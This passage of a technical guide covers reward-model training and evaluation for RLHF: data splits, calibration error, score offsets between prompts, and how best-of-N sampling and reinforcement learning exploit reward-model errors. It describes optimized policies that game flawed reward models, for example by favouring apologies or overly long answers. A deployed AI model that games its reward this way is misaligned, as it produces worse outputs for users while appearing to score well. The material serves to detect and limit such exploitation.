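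If every prompt has the same number of responses, dividing the loss by the number of pairs hardly matters, since Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. If the number varies, the developer has to decide how much more a longer ranking should count. In the simple case above, nine responses provide three times as much information as four when the loss uses all pairs, so the best weight for the longer ranking is three times that of the shorter one. Summing the loss over pairs gives the longer ranking six times the weight, while averaging gives both rankings equal weight.

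The factor of three assumes that the feature matters equally for every prompt. If its effect varies, the extra comparisons on one prompt are partly redundant, and the best factor lies between one and three. Averaging is therefore reasonable when the effect varies a lot between prompts. It also prevents a few long rankings from dominating the training, and it doesn't require the developer to estimate how much the effect varies.

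Dropping ties complicates the average. Suppose only one of the six pairs from four responses has a clear winner. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives that one judgment the weight of a full ranking. Dividing by six gives it a sixth of that weight, which seems more appropriate because the prompt provides less information about which responses are better.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their final reward model for one pass. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but additional passes clearly increased the validation loss. Kaufmann and colleagues trained for two or three passes, with a different model and only about two pairs per prompt. Because the right number of passes can vary, the developer should measure validation loss during training and stop when it begins to rise. Accuracy alone can fail to reveal overfitting, because a model that becomes overconfident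 may still pick the same winners.

This check works only if the validation prompts are absent from the training data. Suppose a developer instead holds out one random pair from each ranking and trains on the rest. A model could then score well by memorizing the order of the responses, without any ability to judge new ones. In a ranking of nine responses, the remaining pairs imply the result of the held-out pair in 28 of 36 cases. The model would get those right and guess on the other eight, for an accuracy of 89%. For four responses, the same calculation gives 75%.

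All the responses to a prompt have to be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Leaving implied pairs out of the test set, as Bao and colleagues did, still allows a training pair and a test pair to share a response. Splitting by prompt may still not be enough when prompts resemble one another. OpenAI split its data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both training and validation data, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. In a dataset of conversations, the split should keep each conversation whole. The legal dataset with six sets of documents per question would need a split by question.

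The effective size of the test set also depends on how many prompts it has. A test set with 500 rankings of nine responses has 18,000 pairs but only 500 prompts. To get a realistic margin of error for the model's accuracy, a developer can repeatedly draw 500 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's pairs together, and measure how much the accuracy varies.

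## Checking calibration within and between prompts

A reward model can pick the winner of most held-out comparisons and still give misleading scores. A gap between two scores may imply that judges will prefer one response 95% of the time when they do so only 80% of the time. Two responses to different prompts may also have equal scores but very different quality. Held-out comparisons within prompts are enough to detect the first problem, but the second requires labels that put responses to different prompts on one scale.

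### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the first problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sorts comparisons into $M$ bins by predicted probability and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,|f_m - p_m|.$$

Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ comparisons, $p_m$ is their average predicted probability, and $f_m$ is the fraction of them in which the predicted outcome occurred. In this invented example, each prediction is the probability that the judge picks the response with the higher score.

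| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction | Judge picked that response | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 61% | 4 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 67% | 8 |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 73% | 12 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The errors average 6.2 percentage points, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin. The model is overconfident, most of all when it predicts a clear winner.

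Binning the probability of the chosen response instead would be a mistake. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that the chosen response wins by definition, so the error could reach zero only for a model that predicted every winner with certainty. A perfectly calibrated model that assigned 73% to the higher-scoring response in every pair would have an error of 39 percentage points.

A low ECE does not make a reward model useful. If the model in the example predicted its overall accuracy, 63.8%, for every favorite, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would no longer separate clear wins from near-ties. Small bins also add to ECE by chance. In a bin of 100 comparisons where the true rate is 80%, the observed rate differs from it by about 3 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero.

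Measured calibration also depends on the test labels. A model that correctly predicts a 73% chance that a single annotator will prefer a response will look underconfident against the majority vote of three annotators, which favors that response 82% of the time. On a benchmark with verified answers, ECE compares the model's confidence with how often it is correct, which may differ from how often people agree with it.

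If a reward model is overconfident everywhere, the developer can divide all its scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Halving the scores in the example lowers the ECE to about 2.5 points and does not change which response wins. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ already partly corrects for the overconfidence. A single constant cannot correct a model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code, so it makes sense to compute ECE separately for different kinds of prompts.

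### How the dataset could cause overconfidence

Repeated pairs, dropped ties and easy pairs could each make a reward model overconfident. These claims rest mostly on reasoning, because no experiment appears to have varied any of the three and measured a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE).

A model that has memorized the order of a prompt's responses keeps widening the gaps between their scores. If the features it used to memorize them also occur in new responses, the gaps there will be too wide as well. Bao and colleagues, whose model overfitted when they included implied pairs, measured its accuracy but not its probabilities. Repetition doesn't always reduce accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their 18 best reward models had trained for two passes over the data instead of the usual one. This doesn't show whether the second pass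 hurt calibration, which can get worse while accuracy improves.

Dropping ties widens the estimated gaps when judges follow the Rao–Kupper model of ties. With $\nu = 2$ and a true gap of 2, judges pick the better response 79% of the time, but a model trained without the ties predicts 93%. An ECE computed on a test set without ties would not reveal this, because the better response also wins 93% of the comparisons in that test set.

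Pairing the best response with the worst does not bias the estimated gaps if a judge labels the pair and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The gaps become biased when the developer takes the label from the same scores used to select the pair. A judge might prefer the best of four responses to the worst 89% of the time, but the dataset then records the best as the winner every time, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A test set of equally easy pairs would again hide the problem.

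The only relevant measurement of ECE comes from an experiment with wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* added increasing amounts of label noise to UltraFeedback, trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested them on RewardBench. ECE fell as the noise increased, probably because noise pulls predictions towards 50%. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a response that would have been labelled better 95% of the time is labelled better only 77% of the time. The original model was therefore probably overconfident on this benchmark. Dividing its scores by a constant would be a better remedy than adding noise, because it leaves the labels intact.

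### Calibration with four responses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used these five categories to test the Bradley–Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard. They converted the four scores for each prompt into the probability that each response is the best, using the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula, and sorted all these probabilities into ten bins. (The formula in their appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Since Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, it presumably means the exponentials of the scores.)

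Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings did not match exactly. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy in the safety and staying-on-topic categories, and least in mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two, whereas one small slip can ruin a math solution that otherwise looks good.

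The expected calibration error (ECE) for predictions over four responses is not comparable with the ECE for pairs. Suppose a model always gives its top-ranked response a 70% probability and the other three 10% each, but the top-ranked response is correct only 60% of the time. The error is 10 points for the top-ranked response and 3.3 points for each of the other three. Because three quarters of the predictions are for the other three, the ECE is only 5 points, half the model's overconfidence about its top-ranked response.

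They also prove that a model with calibrated probabilities for full rankings has calibrated probabilities for pairs, but that the reverse doesn't always hold. In one example, all six orders of three responses are equally likely, but a model assigns a probability of 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its exact reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then correctly 50%, although the ranking probabilities are wrong.

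The difference also appeared in data on how people rank films and political parties. Classifiers trained on pairs predicted pairs well, but the Plackett–Luce model derived from them had poorly calibrated rankings. The classifiers had an extra calibration step, which gave them an advantage on pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend checking pairs first, since an ECE above 10 points on pairs rules out good calibration for longer rankings. ECE becomes uninformative for long rankings because each possible order has a tiny probability, so the errors are tiny too.

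### Questions with several right answers

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with several correct answers each. One asks for a color of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are equally good and "brown" is wrong. The category grades a reward model on whether it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and on whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

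Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "violet" 1.8 and "brown" 1.2. All three correct answers outscore "brown", but their scores span 1.2 points, while the lowest is only 0.6 above "brown". The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between "red" and "violet" into a 77% preference for "red", although neither answer is better. Reinforcement learning with these scores would teach the policy to answer "red" nearly every time. Malik and colleagues designed the category to detect this risk that the policy will lose variety without becoming more correct.

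A high overall score does not guarantee a good result on Ties. One reward model with an overall score of 76.1 scored 88.3 on Ties, while another with an overall score of 75.5 scored 67.4. Ties scores were also less closely related to performance in best-of-16 sampling than scores in most other categories were, but the sampling tasks mostly have one right answer.

The category tests the relative sizes of score gaps rather than the probabilities they imply, so multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result. A model could pass with a gap of 5 between two correct answers, which implies a 99% preference for one of them, as long as wrong answers scored much lower than both. A developer should also check that the actual gaps between equally good answers are close to zero.

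### Ratings instead of score gaps

One alternative is a reward model that predicts ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's probabilities is higher than one drawn from the second's. A second version also uses labels of bad, normal or good for individual responses, and training shifts their probability towards ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, respectively.

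The paper measured ECE on RewardBench after grouping the ratings into those three tiers:

| 32-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, the baseline | 69.6% | 26.7 |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| Ordinal reward model with tier labels | 90.9% | 5.2 |

The last model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of label used in the test. It was also better calibrated but less accurate at comparing responses. On RewardBench's ordinary pairs, the ordinal model scored 88.9% with tier labels and 91.3% without them. The table has no Bradley–Terry reward model, so it does not show that predicting ratings gives better calibration than the usual method. Still, tiers give scores a meaning that pairs cannot, because "good" is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt.

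### Equal scores on different prompts

Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so scores could vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether prompt length was one such reason. They split the 356 single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set at the median length and compared the average response scores between the two halves.

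All 17 released models in this test scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05, within the margin of error. For ten of the models, the gap was clearly larger than the human one. If scores follow a bell curve and the gap is 0.39, a filter that keeps the top 30% of responses overall would keep about 37% of those to short prompts and 23% of those to long prompts.

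However, the human ratings may be a poor standard here. Differences between prompts account for almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six main reward models' scores. HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses to a prompt consecutively and may have judged them against each other. If so, their ratings would hide a real difference in quality between prompts. In the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated each response independently, prompts account for 26% of the variation in human ratings.

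HelpSteer is therefore a better standard, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to judge the 30% of responses that each model scored highest. A random selection would average 2.83 for helpfulness on the 0-to-4 scale, and a perfect selection would average 3.73. The six models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

Nearly all of the shortfall came from choosing responses to the wrong prompts. Redistributing the selection among prompts, without changing any model's ranking within a prompt, could have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06. Some of the gain from redistribution is noise that no model could predict, because each response had a single annotator. Even so, more accurate comparisons within prompts could improve this kind of selection only slightly.

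Subtracting a baseline (the average score of other responses to the same prompt) lowered the quality of all six selections, but by less when the baseline included more responses. The table shows the range of losses across models when the baseline came from the prompt's other HelpSteer responses.

| Responses in the baseline | Loss in average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19–0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14–0.23 |
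| 3 | 0.14–0.21 |
| Unlimited, by extrapolation | 0.10–0.17 |

A baseline of one response adds that response's quirks to the score, and averaging more responses reduces this noise. The rest of the loss comes from removing the useful information in the constants. The extrapolation assumes that the loss shrinks in proportion to the noise. The loss also depends on where the responses come from. For all six models, a baseline of six new responses from a small Qwen model caused a larger loss than a baseline of six from a small Llama model.

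Training on ratings helped more than correcting the scores afterwards. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. When the loss included each response's rating, the responses the model selected on HelpSteer averaged 0.18 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model, while accuracy within prompts was similar (68.1% against 66.8%). A developer who already collects comparisons could therefore gain from also asking for ratings. It is less clear that selecting better responses produces a better policy. In a small test, two AI judges could not distinguish policies trained with DPO on data filtered by raw scores from policies trained with DPO on data filtered by corrected scores.

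### When the constants matter

The effect of adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt depends on what the developer does with them:

| Use of the scores | Effect of the constant |
|---|---|
| Ranking or best-of-N within a prompt | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards normalized within each prompt | None |
| Keeping the top 30% across prompts | Changes which responses remain |
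| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes how many responses pass, and their quality |
| Comparing average scores on different prompts | Can reverse the comparison |

Fixed thresholds are especially unreliable across prompt sets. For each of six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of their HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be justified, since HelpSteer2's responses may be better. A developer who reuses a threshold on new prompts still has to rate a sample of the accepted responses to find out.

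Average scores have the same weakness. When five policies answered different mixtures of prompts, their ranking by average score differed from their ranking on the full set in up to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model. The average can also rise during training because the latest batch had prompts with higher constants.

Some reinforcement learning methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample several responses to a prompt, subtract the average score from each score and usually divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average makes the free constant harmless, since scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become the same rewards as 12, 11, 10 and 9. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any overconfidence that stretches all of a prompt's gaps equally, but it also enlarges tiny gaps. Four equally good answers with scores of 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 end up with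 the same rewards as those two sets, so false preferences among equally good answers become more harmful because a policy can learn from meaningless differences.

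## Testing whether optimization exploits the reward model

A reward model can be accurate and well calibrated on held-out pairs and still fail in use, because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring responses. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of response, they tend to find it. Underrating a good response does less harm, since there are usually other good ones to choose from.

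Suppose a policy's responses to each prompt have true scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores almost all of them perfectly. But one response in 1,000 has a quirk that puts it at the top of the reward model's ranking, although its true score is −2. Best-of-N sampling then gives these results:

| N | Chance that a quirky response is among the N | Average true score of the chosen response |
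|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.07 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.74 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | −0.12 |

On random pairs of responses, this reward model would pick the better one 99.8% of the time. A training set of 1,000 random pairs would contain about two quirky responses, so training on it might not correct the error either.

### Why more data may not help

Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy can keep losing reward however many comparisons the developer collects. Their example has four possible responses, and the true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second:

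| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The dataset compares A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. A and B share the first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the weight of the second. The estimated weight of the first feature therefore depends entirely on the single comparison of B with C. The judge wrongly prefers B in that comparison 27% of the time. When this happens, the fitted reward model gives the first feature a positive weight and scores A above D. A greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, then gives A and loses one point compared with D. The theorem guarantees an average loss of at least 0.1 for any n, and in this example the average loss approaches 0.27 as n grows.

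The loss persists because every additional comparison is between A and B. Eight more comparisons of B with C would cut the chance of the wrong weight from 27% to about 7%. Depth can fail in the same way in a real dataset if all the responses to a prompt share some feature.

Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as a remedy. Their method finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data and judges a policy by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. In effect, it subtracts a larger penalty from a response's score when the data cover its features poorly. With C as the reference point, the penalty on D shrinks as n grows, because many comparisons cover the second feature. The penalty on A stays large, so the pessimistic policy avoids A, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

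This calculation isn't practical for a large neural network, so developers use approximations. One is to penalize drift from the starting model, as in InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues see this penalty as a form of pessimism. Another approximation, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested, is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. This method cannot catch an error that all the models share.

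*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how large an error a small average can hide. In the example with quirky responses, an error of 6 points on one response in 1,000 adds only 0.036 to the average squared error. More generally, let C measure how much more likely the ideal policy makes its responses than the starting model does. An average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ then leaves room for an error of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on responses that the starting model produces once in C samples. The paper proves that, in the worst case, every sampling method loses at least a quarter of that amount.

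They also prove that best-of-N sampling can get worse once N passes some threshold. On the GSM8K math problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Their method limits how much more likely a response can become than it was under the starting model. With this limit, accuracy leveled off instead of falling, but the developer still has to choose how strict to make it.

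### Early measurements with a gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established the usual way to measure this effect. OpenAI's team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized against them. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward for best-of-N followed

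$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets the later decline, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The team chose this formula from experiments with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$ in the formula.

More training data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the team found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes instead of one did not change the gold reward, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

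Penalizing drift did not increase the gold reward that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The theory of pessimism might suggest a larger benefit, although the researchers warned that the result could depend on the training settings.

### How the peak grows with the dataset

In September 2026, a team at MIT proposed a formula for the effect of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena 140k, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and split each prompt's 600 responses into 300 pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to pick the better response in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons.

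For the test, the team sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They used each reward model for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. With M as the number of training comparisons, this peak closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks for the 0.6-billion-parameter models ($R^2 = 0.992$), 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter models. The fit was nearly as good when the team replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. It was also fairly good with noisy labels, where about a third of the winners changed ($R^2 = 0.951$ for the smallest models).

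The data are stronger evidence against fast growth than for $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. At 0.6 billion parameters, a formula with $\sqrt M$ reached an $R^2$ of 0.803, while one with $\log M$ reached 0.990. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, but with exact labels $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger sizes. The two curves are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows only 1.4-fold as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000, and over that range it is almost a straight line in $\log M$. The fit also includes a free constant $a$, which is not in the theory, so it does not test whether the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

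The team increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the experiment measures breadth. The datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. If P is the number of prompts, $\log M$ equals $\log P$ plus a constant, so a formula with either would fit equally well. The results therefore do not show that 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts are as informative as 300,000 on 100,000 prompts. If the correlation between comparisons on the same prompt were 0.2, each prompt's 300 comparisons would be about as informative as five independent ones.

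Returns diminish quickly even when new comparisons come with new prompts. If the formula continues to hold, doubling the largest dataset to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

### Distinct responses and full rankings

The MIT team derive their formula from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent true reward from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy's average gain over the starting policy is then at most

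$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. M comparisons involve at most 2M distinct responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about the others, so a policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. The theory thus implies that the divergence budget K should grow with $\log M$, since optimizing further cannot raise the limit.

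Disjoint pairs cover the most responses and so have the highest upper limit, but they don't reach it. To show that a gain of roughly this size is possible, the team's proof uses the opposite design and compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. The difference is easy to calculate for 36 comparisons with exact labels, if every response suits the prompt and K is unlimited:

| Design | Distinct responses | Upper limit on the gain | Gain actually possible |
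|---|---|---|---|
| 36 disjoint pairs | 72 | 2.93σ | 0.56σ |
| 12 rankings of three | 36 | 2.69σ | 0.85σ |
| 6 rankings of four | 24 | 2.54σ | 1.03σ |
| 1 ranking of nine | 9 | 2.15σ | 1.49σ |

Disjoint pairs show which responses won but not which winner is best, so the policy can do no better than pick any winner. The possible gain would stay at 0.56σ even with 300,000 pairs. A knockout tournament would do better than any design in the table, finding the best of 37 responses with 36 comparisons and gaining about 2.1σ. The theorem doesn't cover tournaments, though, because it assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance.

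In the experiment, however, the gold reward on new responses to new prompts kept rising as the team added disjoint pairs. The theory is consistent with slow growth, but it does not explain where this growth came from because it treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. A real reward model learns features that responses share, such as correct code or a clear structure, and can apply them to new responses.

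The table is therefore a poor guide to dividing a budget between prompts and responses. It favors rankings because the policy can choose among responses the judge has already seen. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, which is a reason to prefer more prompts over more responses per prompt, as Hou and colleagues found for math solutions.

Several responses per prompt may still help a model ignore superficial features. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a response. They reasoned that responses to one prompt share its intent but differ in style, so training on several should teach the network to disregard style. They tested whether the network matched a prompt more closely to a good response than to a rewrite of that response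 in a different style.

A network trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each reached 87.7% accuracy, higher than one trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each. But three of the four responses came from three additional language models, so the more varied sources may explain the advantage. The network also isn't a reward model, and it could not distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. When Lu and colleagues used its output as an extra signal in training a reward model, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

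### Test sets that predict the result of optimization

Optimizing a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually rely on accuracy on a test set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* examined how well this works. The team trained ten reward models from the same language model, after flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimized a policy against each copy and measured its gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

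They did this for best-of-N and for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. The table shows how closely different test results matched the ranking of the policies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Test result | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
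| Expected calibration error with five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor in this setting. This makes sense for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. Using five responses improved the prediction only slightly, but it also made the result vary less between samples of test responses.

The five-response test sets also contained more responses and more pairs. When the team held the total number of responses constant, having more responses per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts. This comparison gives an advantage to sets with more responses per prompt, because 5,000 responses form 2,500 pairs when each prompt has two responses and 10,000 pairs when each has five.

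The team also made a fairer comparison by counting the pairwise judgments that a noisy simulated annotator needed to sort the responses. For the same number of judgments, more responses per prompt still made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, but the benefit diminished quickly. There was no clear benefit for PPO. A developer who plans to use best-of-N could therefore reasonably collect four or five responses per test prompt, even if the training data have only two.

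The most useful test pairs also depended on the optimization method. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the results best when the chosen response was middling and the rejected one was worse. For PPO, the best test pairs had a very good response and a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the quality range. Taking the test responses from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve the predictions. Replacing test prompts with other prompts made accuracy a worse predictor for PPO, so the test prompts should resemble those the policy will receive.

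Accuracy cannot fully predict exploitation because it ignores where the errors are. If the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the gold reward always rises by a fixed fraction $f$ of the increase in the reward model's score. For a pairwise accuracy of $a$, measured against the gold scores,

$$f = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

Half of the apparent gain is real when accuracy is 75%, and 79% is real when accuracy is 85%. In this case the gold reward never falls, but in the experiments, reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently. With one gold model there was almost no decline as N grew, while with another the gold reward declined for nearly every copy.

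Flipping labels at random is also an artificial way to make a reward model worse, because annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern. When the team instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results less well than when the reward models differed in size.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also supports using more than two responses per test prompt. Its math benchmark compares one correct solution with many incorrect ones. Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with the performance of optimized policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. A reward model that wins 90% of independent pairs would rank the correct solution above all of nine incorrect ones only 39% of the time, so this format reveals weaknesses that pairs can miss. The benchmark also keeps correct and incorrect solutions similar in form, which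 may account for part of its advantage.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) recommends treating the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the end goal. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be impossible to exploit but also useless.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, regard a full training run as the gold standard and use cheaper tests to predict its outcome. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how they checked these predictions against human votes. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, had nine reward models choose among them, and trained one policy with DPO on each reward model's choices. They then collected 12,190 votes on the policies from visitors to the Chatbot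 Arena website. This method avoids relying on a gold model, but few developers could repeat it for every change to a dataset.

### A practical test

A best-of-N test takes much less compute, and a developer can use the same responses to test any number of reward models. It requires new prompts of the kind the policy will receive. The 128 prompts in the MIT experiment are enough to reveal large effects. The developer samples many responses to each prompt (for example, 4,096) from the starting policy and scores them all with both the reward model and a gold model.

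There is no need to draw new samples for each value of N. Sort a prompt's S responses from the lowest to the highest reward model score, and let $g_i$ be the gold score of the response in position $i$. The average gold score of the best of N is then

$$\hat R(N) = \sum_{i=N}^{S} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\, g_i.$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ has the highest reward model score in a random group of N responses. The MIT team used a similar estimator. When N equals S, the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so S should be several times the largest N of interest.

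The developer then averages the results over prompts and plots both scores against N on a logarithmic scale, with both curves starting from zero at N = 1. The shapes of the curves suggest different problems:

| As N grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise, gold by a steady fraction of the other | Random errors, but no exploitation |
| The reward model's score rises and gold levels off | The reward model cannot tell the best responses apart |
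| The reward model's score rises and gold falls | Exploitation |
| Gold rises on average but falls for one kind of prompt | Exploitation limited to that kind |

An average can hide a few very bad responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole distributions of scores, noting that average rewards miss differences at the high end, which matter most for optimization. A simple version is to plot the lowest tenth of the selected responses' gold scores alongside the average.

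Reading the responses selected at large N often reveals the cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The OpenAI team that used InstructGPT's reward model as its gold reward model had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. A developer who suspects such a feature can compare how often it appears in the responses selected at N = 1 and N = 1,024. Removing the feature from some responses and scoring them again shows whether it caused the high scores.

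The gold model may have the same weaknesses as the reward model, especially if both learned from similar data. If both overrate long answers, the gold curve will keep rising while the responses get worse. People can check this by comparing the best of 64 responses with the best of 1,024 for each prompt, without knowing which is which. With 400 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and the comparisons would cost between $40 and $280 at the prices Skywork's dataset builders estimated. In the example with quirky responses, people would prefer the best of 64 for about 58% of prompts if those 64 were among the 1,024.

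The same test can compare two dataset shapes that cost the same to label, if the developer trains several reward models on each with different random seeds. The useful results are the peak gold reward, the N at which it occurs, and the decline from there to the largest N. The developer should choose N on half of the test prompts and measure the gold reward on the other half, because picking the highest point of a noisy curve overstates the peak.

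A reward model that passes this test can still fail in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with a different base model or different training prompts from the policy's could do well in best-of-N sampling and still lag in PPO. A developer who plans to use PPO should therefore also do a short PPO run and track the gold reward on new prompts. Plotting the gold reward against the reward model's score gives a better comparison with best-of-N than plotting it against the KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence to reach the same score.
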